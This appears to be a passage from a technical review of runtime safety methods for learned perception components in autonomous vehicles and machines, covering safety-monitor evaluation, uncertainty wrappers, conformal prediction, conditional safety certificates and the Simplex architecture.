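Input monitors are still worth using. If engineers have never tested the detector in snow, they have no evidence that it works there, so a cautiously designed vehicle should not rely on it in those conditions.

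### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for comparing monitors. In the simplest version, all wrong answers are equally dangerous, and each measure is a share of all test images:

- Safety gain is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor rejects its output.
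- Residual hazard is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor accepts its output.
- Availability cost is the share on which the component is right and the monitor rejects its output.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the component's error rate. The safety gain divided by the error rate is the monitor's coverage, the share of errors it catches.

In the general version, engineers assign a safety value and a mission value to what happens after each output. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement then counts as less dangerous than missing one on the road. Safety gain is the average safety value with the monitor minus the average without it. It can be negative because rejecting a correct output is sometimes dangerous. Guerin and colleagues consider it an advantage that choosing these values makes engineers state their assumptions about what is dangerous.

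The measures apply only to the component that was tested, under the test conditions. Retraining the component can change them, even if the monitor stays the same. *Impact of machine learning on safety monitors* notes that training could in theory make a monitor less effective, if the component stopped making the errors that the monitor catches and kept making the others.

### The landing study

Dario and colleagues used these measures to test all three kinds of monitor on an aviation task. A camera films the approach to an airport, and a detector has to find the runway in each image so that other software can calculate the aircraft's position. The detector was a small version of YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors.

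The researchers used synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images met the operating conditions they had defined, so they discarded the rest. They used images of 22 runways to train the detector and images of five others to tune it, then tested it on 2,212 images of another 79 runways. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported one that did not exist, or drew an inaccurate box around it. A box counted as accurate if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered.

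The conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees. The operating conditions also required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the dataset has no weather information.

The input monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, irregularity and number of edges. It rejected an image if any of the four values was more extreme than nearly all those in the training data.

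The output monitor used the numbers in the network's last layer. The researchers collected these numbers for correct detections in the training images, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of values in each group. The monitor rejected a detection whose numbers fell outside all these ranges.

The first three columns of results are shares of all test images. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of rejected images that the detector got wrong.

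| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Conditions and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Conditions and output | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Input and output | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
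| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the detector's errors. Their combined safety gain was nearly the sum of their individual gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors catch different errors. But the monitors still accepted a wrong output on about one image in ten, and they rejected a correct output on nearly a third of all images.

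The monitors rejected 40.8% of all images. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images, so they cut the error rate by much less than half. Their safety gain was 9.7%, only slightly more than the 8.2% expected from rejecting the same number of images at random. The conditions monitor and the input monitor were each only slightly better than random rejection. The detector was wrong on 38% of the images the output monitor rejected, almost twice the share expected from random rejection.

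This comparison makes the conditions monitor look slightly worse than it is. An aircraft outside its operating conditions should not rely on the detector, even when the detector happens to find the runway, but the comparison counts every such rejection as lost availability.

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the test images with fog, noise, excess brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the conditions monitor could not have noticed any difference, and they tested only the other two. These are three of the 15 cases:

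| Degradation | Errors without a monitor | Residual hazard, input monitor | Availability cost, input monitor | Residual hazard, output monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |

The input monitor removed all errors under strong noise by rejecting every image. In strong fog, it rejected about 95% of the images, although the detector was right on most of them. Medium frosted-glass blur hardly affected the four properties the monitor measured, and the monitor caught fewer errors than random rejection of the same number of images would have.

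The output monitor relied on values inside the network, and noise changed those values too, so the monitor missed most errors just when the detector was making the most. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the output monitor on the rest. They also conclude that such monitors still leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

The study used deliberately simple monitors and a small detector, so other monitors and detectors may do better. It also treated each image separately, whereas an aircraft could use the next image if a monitor rejects one. This helps only if the cause of the rejection has gone by then, and fog would usually still be there.

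### Monitors trained on the component's mistakes

A monitor can also learn when the component tends to fail. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe how to build one for a network that recognises road signs. They start with clear images and add haze and blur. For haze of strength ε, between 0 and 1, each pixel *x* becomes

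x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

where *C* is the colour of the haze. Five strengths of haze and five of blur would give 25 versions of the dataset. The researchers measure the network's accuracy on each version and assign it a safety level. For example, accuracy above 90% might mean normal operation and accuracy below 20% an emergency stop. A second model then learns to predict the safety level from an image.

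This monitor can recognise conditions in which the network often fails, but it does not learn which particular signs the network misreads. It learns only about problems that engineers thought to simulate.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor with rules that people can read. It sorts driving conditions into groups, such as overcast days on city streets with a certain brightness and contrast, and predicts whether a car detector is reliable in each group. The researchers compared it with three other trained monitors and one that raised alarms at random, using only conditions in which they already considered the detector reliable.

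Two of the trained monitors were no better than the random one at catching missed objects. The paper's own monitor had a safety gain of zero on the most dangerous errors, failures to detect a stopped car ahead, and an availability cost of 3.2%. A neural network caught most of these errors but had an availability cost of 77%. According to the abstract, the paper's monitor increased safety more than other monitors did, but these figures do not support that.

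The evidence is thin, however, because dangerous errors occurred in only about 0.5% of the images, or roughly 11. The published figures are also inconsistent. Safety gain plus residual hazard should be the same for every monitor on the same images, but for missed objects in general the sum ranges from 0.40 to 0.47.

### Uncertainty wrappers

A monitor that only accepts or rejects gives the vehicle no number to use in its risk calculation. SINADRA's Bayesian network, for example, needs the probability that a reported pedestrian is really there. Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE developed uncertainty wrappers to supply such numbers.

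*Uncertainty* here means the probability that the component's answer is wrong. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), a wrapper distinguishes three sources of uncertainty. The model may fit even good data imperfectly, the input may be poor, or the system may be outside the scope the model was built for.

To build a wrapper, engineers run the component on labelled test data and record conditions such as rain, blur and darkness. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, then sorts the cases into groups with different error rates. One group might contain sharp daytime images without rain, and another blurred images in rain. For each group, the engineers calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. During operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and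 reports that group's bound.

Suppose a group contains 1,000 frames, and the detector made no errors on them. As with failure-free test hours, the 95% upper bound is the error rate *p* at which the probability of such a run, (1 − p)^1000, falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The wrapper can therefore report an error rate of at most 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With only 50 error-free frames, the bound would be 5.8%. Narrower groups describe the current conditions better but contain fewer frames, so their bounds are looser.

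The calculation assumes the frames are independent. At ten frames a second, 1,000 consecutive frames cover less than two minutes of driving. Many of them show the same people against the same background, so they provide much less evidence than 1,000 frames from different journeys.

The bound also applies only within the intended scope, so the wrapper has to allow for the chance that the vehicle is outside it. A cautious calculation treats every answer outside the scope as wrong. If the chance of being outside is 2%, the total uncertainty is 1 − 0.98 × 0.997, or about 2.3%. Most of that comes from doubt about the scope rather than from the errors in the test data.

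With a decision tree, a small change in blur can move an image into another group and make its uncertainty estimate jump. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* looks for ways to soften the boundaries between groups. It also cites a 2021 comparison of uncertainty wrappers with deep ensembles, which estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks. In that comparison, Jöckel and Kläs found wrappers particularly useful when training data was limited. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies a wrapper to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique for analysing cells, so that users can decide how far to rely on each result.

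A wrapper can be accurate on average and still be useless. If a detector is wrong on 2% of frames, a wrapper that always reports 2% is right on average but cannot distinguish a clear day from a snowstorm. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) therefore uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the reported probability of an error and what happened, counted as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The score breaks down into

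Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance depends only on the component's error rate. Resolution measures how well the wrapper separates easy cases from hard ones, and is zero if the wrapper always reports 2%. Unreliability measures how far the reported probabilities are from the observed error rates. For safety, the important part of unreliability is overconfidence, where the wrapper reports less uncertainty than it should.

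### Estimating performance by situation: CUBICS

Engineers can also update such estimates with data from the road. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, a paper from August 2026, propose collecting this data in shadow mode, in which the component runs in a vehicle but does not influence its driving. Their method divides the operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps a separate count of successes *r* and failures *s* for each. With the standard settings, the estimated probability of success *E* and the remaining uncertainty *u* are

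E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2) and u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

An untested situation has E = 0.5 and u = 1, and the uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the vehicle can't identify its situation with certainty, CUBICS divides the evidence among the possible situations. For example, if the probability of rain is 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

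Herd and colleagues first ran a simulation with known failure rates, and after 5,000 cycles the estimates had converged on these rates. They then tested a recent YOLO detector on BDD100K, a collection of driving images with labels for weather and time of day. These are the results for detecting people:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated success | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
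| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure barely reflects the poor performance in fog because few of the images were foggy. That row has only 22 people, so the true success rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. An engineer could collect more data or prohibit the vehicle from relying on the detector in fog at dawn and dusk. The dataset had only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple count would give a success rate of 0% for such trucks, while CUBICS estimates 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67.

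The detector's success rate, which is low even on clear days, counts distant and mostly hidden people, so it does not mean that a car would overlook a third of the people in its path. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gives no extra weight to a missed pedestrian close to the car.

The results also depend on identifying the situation correctly. Wrongly assigning some clear-day results to fog made the estimate for fog too optimistic, and the small number of real foggy cases made the effect stronger. The method gives old results the same weight as new ones, so it reacts slowly if performance changes. The number of situations is also a problem, since ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 situations, and most of them would have little or no data.

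### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a single answer into a range wide enough to contain the truth with a chosen frequency. Suppose a detector estimates the distance to each pedestrian. Engineers collect *n* calibration cases, which they have not used for training, and give each one a score. Here the score is the size of the error in metres. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take as their threshold the score at position

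⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and α = 1%, the position is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.8 m, the vehicle assumes that each pedestrian may be up to 0.8 m nearer or farther away than the detector estimates.

If a new case resembles the 999 calibration cases, so that all 1,000 could equally well have come in any order, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it is no larger than the 990th smallest calibration error is therefore at least 99%. This holds for any model, but a bad one gets a wide range. If the engineers count a missed pedestrian as an infinite error, ten misses among the 999 cases make the threshold infinite, and the range gives the vehicle no information.

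The method guarantees that at least 99% of ranges will contain the true distance, averaged over new cases and over possible sets of calibration data. The chance can be lower for the pedestrian currently in front of the vehicle. If 5% of cases occur in fog, and all the errors beyond the threshold occur there, the overall error rate can be 1% while the rate in fog is 20%. Engineers can calibrate separately for fog if they have enough foggy cases.

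The guarantee also fails if conditions change. If the engineers collected all the calibration data in summer, winter cases are not interchangeable with the calibration cases, and the errors may be much larger. The basic method doesn't detect this, so the vehicle still needs a monitor for its inputs or conditions.

Very small error rates need a lot of data. For α = 0.000001, or one in a million, with fewer than 999,999 calibration cases the position in the sorted list exceeds *n*, so the threshold is infinite. With exactly 999,999, the threshold is the largest error in the set, so a single bad label could determine it. Even this error rate is high for a vehicle that processes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, because it allows an error beyond the threshold about once every 28 hours on average. Most such errors would be harmless, but the target for cars is one dangerous failure in ten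 million hours.

In the simple version, the range has the same width in every case. Engineers can instead make it wider when the model's prediction is less certain, and a monitor can reject an answer whose range is too wide. Dario and colleagues therefore classify conformal prediction as a technique for output monitors, though they did not test it in the landing study.

### Choosing the probability in advance

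Some researchers want the user to set an acceptable probability of harm and the system to choose only actions that keep the risk within that limit. This probability needs a careful definition. According to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), requiring a particular trained model to be safe with 95% probability makes no sense, because the model either meets the definition of safe or does not. The 95% in an uncertainty wrapper avoids this problem because it describes the procedure for calculating bounds. If engineers applied the procedure to many independent sets of test data, at least 95% of the bounds would be correct, but they cannot tell whether the bound they have is correct.

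A Bayesian probability can describe uncertainty about a fixed fact. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a system for which the correct safety rule is unknown. The system assigns each of many theories about what is harmful a weight based on its prior probability and how well it explains the data. It rejects an action if the weighted probability of harm is too high. Developers do not have to write down the safety rule, but the system can still allow a harmful action if the correct theory has too little weight.

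When a system combines several uncertain judgements, their errors may not be independent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) does not assume independence when it calculates an upper bound on the risk that a software agent breaks a rule.

*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for any kind of AI model. The user sets a limit *r* on the probability of breaking a safety constraint. A second model classifies each possible action as safe or unsafe, and its accuracy is measured on labelled test data. The method uses these measurements to calculate the probability that an action is unsafe given its classification. The system then picks the best action for which this probability is at most *r*. If no action qualifies, it uses a default, such as braking as hard as possible.

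The researchers also use the test data to improve the second model, so the model could learn the test cases and appear more reliable than it is. To compensate, they calculate how its classifications would change if its outputs were slightly different, and use the least favourable result. They prove that this gives an upper bound on the probability of harm if the safety margin is large enough and the test data is similar enough to the data the system handles in use.

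Kim and colleagues tested the method on ten million simulated cases in which a robot had to reach a goal without entering dangerous areas. It kept the collision rate below 10⁻⁴, which none of the methods they compared it with achieved. They report up to 140 times better safety than existing methods at the same performance.

They also derive a limit on how much test data is necessary. If α is the highest acceptable probability of misclassifying an action and *d* is the number of values in each input, the number of cases is at most

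N = A × α^(−d)

where *A* is a constant. For an input of ten numbers, halving α multiplies this limit by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The true requirement may be lower, but for a camera image with thousands of pixels, the formula gives no usable assurance that any realistic amount of data would be enough.

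## How do these assessments become limits on what the AI component may do?

The delivery vehicle now has one estimate of how dangerous the street is and another of how well its pedestrian detector is working. To turn these estimates into a speed limit, engineers have to decide in advance what the vehicle must be capable of in each kind of situation and how it should behave when it falls short.

### The dynamic risk management loop

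Schneider and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE describe dynamic risk management as a loop that a machine repeats throughout its operation:

1. It monitors its surroundings and its own condition, using its sensors, internal health checks and data from other machines.
2. It assesses the risk of the current situation and of what it intends to do next.
3. It assesses its own capabilities, such as how far it can see and how hard it can brake.
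4. It plans the most productive behaviour that is still safe.
5. It carries out the plan.

The risk assessment produces requirements, and the capability assessment determines which of them the machine can meet. Outside a school, for instance, the delivery vehicle might need to be able to stop within 2 m. If its brakes and sensors allow this only up to 9 km/h, the planning step limits the vehicle to that speed.

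A machine's capabilities change when its brakes wear, a sensor fails, fog sets in or another machine sends it poorer data. If it cannot determine its current capabilities, it has to assume the worst case. The ordinary driving software still has its own safety rules, and the loop adjusts values in those rules that developers would otherwise have fixed in advance, such as the braking ability in an RSS distance rule.

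Uncertainty about what the detector sees lowers the assessed capability, and it can also raise the assessed risk, because an undetected person may be present. Schneider and colleagues warn that engineers must separate these two effects carefully. Otherwise the system might count the same fog twice and slow the vehicle more than necessary.

They expect capability assessment to be fairly easy to build to a high integrity level because it needs only simple true-or-false logic, whereas predicting risk may need AI. But an input to that logic, such as a judgement that the air is clear, may be much harder to get right.

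### Conditional safety certificates

Fraunhofer IESE's main method for capability assessment is the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, which Schneider and Trapp set out in a journal article. Unlike an ordinary certificate, which covers a fixed product, a ConSert contains several possible guarantees, ranked from best to worst, each with its own conditions. Engineers write the guarantees during development, and a safety expert or an independent body checks the argument behind them. During operation, the machine only has to check which conditions hold and select the best guarantee available.

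Some conditions are demands, which another system has to meet. Others are runtime evidence, which the machine checks for itself, such as the temperature or the health of a sensor. The certificate combines the conditions with "and" and "or".

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies this to two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the front truck, and software controls how far behind it the rear truck follows. The rear truck can guarantee safety at a short distance only if the radio delay is below 300 milliseconds, its own speed measurement is working, and the front truck guarantees that the speed it reports is at most 2 km/h too high. The front truck can guarantee this while two different speed measurements work, one based on its wheels and one on its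 engine speed. If the wheel measurement fails, it can guarantee only that the reported speed is at most 4 km/h too high, and the rear truck drops back a little instead of ending the cooperation.

The extra distance is small. At 80 km/h, a truck that brakes at 9.81 m/s² stops in 25.2 m. If it is driving 2 km/h slower than reported, it stops 1.2 m sooner, and if it is driving 4 km/h slower, 2.5 m sooner. All else being equal, the failed sensor therefore adds a little over a metre to the distance the trucks must keep. Without the second guarantee, engineers would have to choose between keeping the longer distance all the time and separating the trucks whenever the sensor failed.

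Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the introduction to a handbook on ConSerts, describes two kinds of check. When systems first connect, software compares their certificates to check whether they could work together safely. Each demand needs a guarantee of the same type that covers the required range of values. While the systems work together, each one keeps evaluating its conditions and passes its current guarantees to the others. In the handbook's sample code, an unknown value counts as an unmet condition, so a sensor that stops sending data can weaken a guarantee but never strengthen it.

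The handbook's worked example is a robot arm that shares a workspace with people. A laser scanner guarantees a length of time during which nobody can reach the arm. The calculation assumes people approach at 1.6 m/s, so every 0.8 m of clear floor beyond what the scanner needs for its own response adds half a second. The certificate for the workspace subtracts the time messages take to arrive. The arm then uses the fastest speed setting from which it can stop in the remaining time.

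### A tractor and a baler

A baler is a machine that a tractor pulls across a field to gather cut crop and pack it into bales. A technology called Tractor Implement Management lets the baler control the tractor's speed and steering. The two machines often come from different manufacturers, and neither manufacturer knows the safety properties of the other's product. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, explain that the products then on the market worked only in particular pairs that the manufacturers had analysed together. There are far too many combinations to analyse all of them this way.

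In the example, the manufacturer of the baling software is responsible for the safety of the whole combination. Someone has to be, because a combination can be unsafe even if each part is safe. A tractor that accelerates as commanded is safe by itself, but it becomes dangerous if the baler sends the command while someone is standing in front of the tractor.

The manufacturer begins with the hazards. One is that the tractor moves off by itself from a standstill, for instance after stopping to eject a bale. The farm machinery standard ISO 25119 grades protection against such hazards in agricultural performance levels (AgPL), its version of integrity levels. Near houses, where bystanders might be present for 1% to 10% of the operating time, this hazard requires level d. Elsewhere the figure is 0.1% to 1%, and level c is enough. The baling software can therefore offer three guarantees:

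- The high guarantee allows full automation everywhere and requires level d.
- The medium guarantee allows full automation only in certain areas.
- The default guarantee always holds, but the tractor may not steer automatically or accelerate from a standstill.

When the farmer connects the machines, the evaluation starts with the devices that depend on no others. They check their own evidence and pass their guarantees up to the devices that rely on them, until the results reach the baling software at the top.

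Suppose the tractor's protection against moving off by itself meets only level c. On a remote field, its satellite position and a map satisfy the condition for the medium guarantee, so the baler may restart the tractor after each bale. On a field beside a housing estate, only the default guarantee holds, and the farmer has to drive off by hand. This arrangement requires the position and the map to be safe too, which Schneider and colleagues assume for the example. The tractor and truck examples are designs, not field trials.

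### From a guarantee to a speed limit

A learned component can have a ConSert too, with its monitors supplying the runtime evidence. Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector guarantees to find pedestrians up to 20 m away in clear air and up to 8 m away in fog. At speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, the vehicle's stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The vehicle must be able to stop within the guaranteed range. Solving for the speed gives

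v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the limits are:

| Confirmed condition | Guaranteed range | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 20 m | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) |
| Fog | 8 m | 6.2 m/s (22 km/h) |
| Neither | None | 0 |

Fog cuts the range by 60% but the speed limit by only 42%, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The same formula uses guarantees from other parts of the vehicle. If the road is also slippery and the guaranteed braking deceleration is only 2 m/s², the limit in fog falls to 4.7 m/s (17 km/h).

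These limits protect a pedestrian standing in plain view in the vehicle's path, but not a child who steps out from behind a parked car 3 m ahead. The risk assessment therefore sets a separate limit, and the vehicle follows whichever is lower. On the empty road in the earlier example, the detector's limit would be 39 km/h, but the risk rules allow only 30 km/h.

Regulators have considered similar rules. According to a 2021 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a group preparing the UN regulation on automated lane keeping for higher speeds discussed how cars should adapt their speed if their braking or detection range deteriorates. RDW's *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority, gives the maximum speed as 60 km/h in the first version of the regulation and 130 km/h in the next. With the reaction time and braking used above, a car needs 43 m to stop from 60 km/h and 181 m from 130 km/h, so its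 sensors must detect obstacles about four times as far away at the higher speed.

### How much may the machine change?

Trapp, writing for Fraunhofer IKS, distinguishes three levels at which a machine could adapt its own safety: its architecture, its safety requirements, and its judgement of risk.

At the architecture level, the machine changes which components it uses and their settings. Trapp's example is a car's yaw-rate sensor, which measures how quickly the car is turning. When the car drives into a cold, foggy valley, the drop in temperature puts the sensor out of calibration. While the sensor recalibrates, the car instead uses an estimate calculated from other data. The estimate is less accurate, so the components that use it have to switch algorithms or change their settings, and the components that depend on those may have to adapt too.

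Engineers approve every variant beforehand, and the car only chooses among them. Contracts such as ConSerts keep the work manageable. Five components with four configurations each can form 1,024 combinations, but engineers need to write only 20 contracts. They must still show that the contracts together prevent the hazard. The speed limits for clear air and fog fit this level because engineers calculated them in advance.

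The people mover changes its safety requirements when it switches from its driving rules to its rules for creeping through a crowd. A distance sensor is enough for the driving rules, but under the crowd rules the vehicle must also detect whether people are paying attention. It selects the requirements, then looks for the configuration that best meets them. Engineers must therefore show that each set of rules is safe in its own situation, that the vehicle recognises the situation correctly, and that any configuration it might choose satisfies the rules. If the vehicle selects the wrong rules, it could creep towards people for whom it should have stopped.

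At the risk level, the machine would decide for itself which risks are acceptable, a decision Trapp wants to leave to people. This level would be the hardest to assure. An assessor can compare a choice of components with a list of approved variants, but if the machine set its own standard of acceptable risk, there would be no fixed requirement to test it against. The assessor would have to show that the machine's judgement was sound even in situations nobody had examined.

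### When the detector's range is only an estimate

The guarantee that the tractor won't move off by itself has an integrity level, but nobody can yet justify one for a learned pedestrian detector. Its 8 m range in fog comes from test data, which might show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of people within that distance. The speed limit then guarantees only that the vehicle will stop in time if the detector finds the person at 8 m.

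Suppose the AI component doesn't detect a person until they are 6 m away. At 6.2 m/s, the vehicle travels 3.1 m before it starts to brake and hits the person at 4 m/s, or 14 km/h. If the engineers had assumed a range of 5 m, the limit would have been 4.6 m/s, or 17 km/h, and the vehicle would have stopped in time. A shorter assumed range makes such failures rarer, but the engineers still need data to show how often they happen.

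*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) takes the same cautious approach more formally. Its method identifies the situations compatible with the perception component's output and acts as if the riskiest one were real. For example, a lane-following car would act as though it were as far from the centre of its lane as the output allows. The paper proves that this keeps the system safe if the true situation is always among those considered. For a learned component, the evidence that this condition holds again comes from samples.

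The true-or-false logic of ConSerts also discards information. If a condition requires 99% reliability, estimates of 99.1% and 99.9% lead to the same speed. Schneider and colleagues suggest that more powerful versions could calculate with probabilities. In a simulation of automated parking, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used a Bayesian network to turn the weather, road type and car's speed into a confidence score that changed as the car drove. Engineers would still have to decide how fast the car may go at each score.

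The uncertainty estimated from a single image is often so high that the vehicle would react too frequently. Schneider and colleagues therefore point to methods that combine estimates from several images, but waiting for more images can delay the response to a real change.

### When a condition changes between two checks

The monitors in Fraunhofer IESE's handbook take a majority vote over the most recent readings, so a single faulty reading does not change the guarantee. If a monitor uses three readings and checks ten times a second, a real change can take up to 0.2 seconds to register. At 10.8 m/s, the delivery vehicle travels 2.2 m in that time.

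Even if the system detects a change in conditions immediately, the vehicle may not slow down in time. Suppose it enters a dense fog bank at 10.8 m/s, and the detector's range drops at once from 20 m to 8 m. After the half-second reaction time, the vehicle needs another 1.1 seconds of braking to slow to the new limit. If a pedestrian is standing 8 m ahead when the range drops, the vehicle hits them at 9.8 m/s (35 km/h), although it was within the correct limit at every earlier check.

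A guarantee therefore needs to include how long it will remain valid. Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, gives the example of a car that needs 20 milliseconds to calculate and verify a new control command when its current safety certificate is valid for only another 19. A check of only whether the certificate is valid now would pass, even though the certificate will expire before the new command is ready.

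Malik's method converts distance into time. In a simulation of one car following another, the required gap is 5.55 m: a 3 m minimum, 0.5 m for measurement error and 2.05 m from the stopping-distance formula. A calculation prepared in advance converts any additional gap into seconds of remaining validity, so an extra 5 m gives 0.72 seconds. Malik proves that the car stays safe if it switches to a fallback as soon as the remaining validity is no longer than the interval between checks. The proof assumes that the fallback takes effect immediately and is safe from every state in which the car might need it. To avoid the fallback, the car has to start calculating its next command early enough.

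In the simulations, two simpler methods reacted only once the gap had shrunk to a fixed distance. This was too late, and they violated the safety limit in every setting. Malik's method never violated it and took 2 microseconds per check, compared with 121 for a method that simulated the car's motion each time.

The conversion from distance to time works because physics limits how quickly the gap between two cars can shrink. A fog bank has no comparable limit, so engineers would have to derive one from weather data or make the vehicle slow down before it reaches places where fog is likely.

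Some changes are instantaneous. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) describes a car following another on a highway at the distance RSS prescribes. The car in front changes lanes at the last moment to avoid a broken-down truck, and the truck becomes the nearest obstacle. RSS allowed for the car in front to brake, but not for a stationary truck to take its place. With the values used earlier for 90 km/h, the following car keeps a distance of 40.5 m. The truck is then perhaps 45 m away, and the car may need 72.4 m to stop.

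Wolf argues that the car should consider its wider surroundings and allow for the truck earlier. Wolf thinks adding a rule for this case would not be enough, because no specification can cover every new situation. The car could instead always keep its full stopping distance from the vehicle in front, but that would again mean driving for the worst case.

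## How can a simple trusted controller keep an untrusted one within safe limits?

A speed limit makes the AI component's mistakes less harmful but does not prevent them. At a permitted 17 km/h, the delivery vehicle's software can still steer towards a parked car or fail to brake for it. Engineers therefore add a trusted controller and a monitor that hands control to it while there is still time to avoid the collision.

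### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed with colleagues. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, write that its original purpose was to test complex new controllers safely on safety-critical systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller (the untrusted one), a high-assurance controller (the trusted one) and a decision module that switches between them (the monitor). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

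In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow, simple sorting method is correct but can't verify a fast, complicated one. A small verified program lets the fast method rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, then checks in one pass that they are in order. If the fast method fails this check or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast method does, and would be even if a person sorting by hand took its place.

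Controlling a machine is harder because the monitor often can't check whether a command is correct. Whether a vehicle should steer two degrees to the left depends on where it is going and what is around it. In Sha's solution, the monitor checks only whether the trusted controller could still keep the machine stable after the command. If it might not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise the monitor gives the command "the benefit of doubt" and allows it, even if it is a poor one.

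Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747. Airlines had used those laws for over 25 years, and engineers understood them well. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

### Recoverable states and the proof

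*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operating limits. A car 2 m from a wall and driving toward it at 50 km/h is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine in recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can still keep all future states admissible.

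The proof that this works needs a model of how the machine moves. If the machine is in state *x* and receives the command *u*, its state at the next check is

x′ = f(x, u, w)

where *w* is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that can take any value in a known set *W*. Let T(x) be the trusted controller's command in state *x*. Engineers look for a set of states *R* that meets two conditions:

- Every state in *R* is admissible.
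- If *x* is in *R*, then f(x, T(x), w) is also in *R*, for every *w* in *W*.

The monitor allows an untrusted command *u* only if f(x, u, w) is in *R* for every *w* in *W*. Otherwise it applies the trusted controller's command.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the machine starts in *R*. If the monitor allows the untrusted command, the next state is in *R*, because the monitor has just checked this. If the monitor rejects the command, the trusted controller acts, and the next state is in *R* by the second condition. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the machine is in *R* at each one, and every state in *R* is admissible. Engineers must also show that the machine stays in admissible states between checks, which is usually easy if the checks are frequent.

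The proof does not depend on the untrusted controller, which could be a neural network, a program under an attacker's control or a generator of random commands. Developers can therefore retrain it without repeating the proof.

### A vehicle approaching an obstacle

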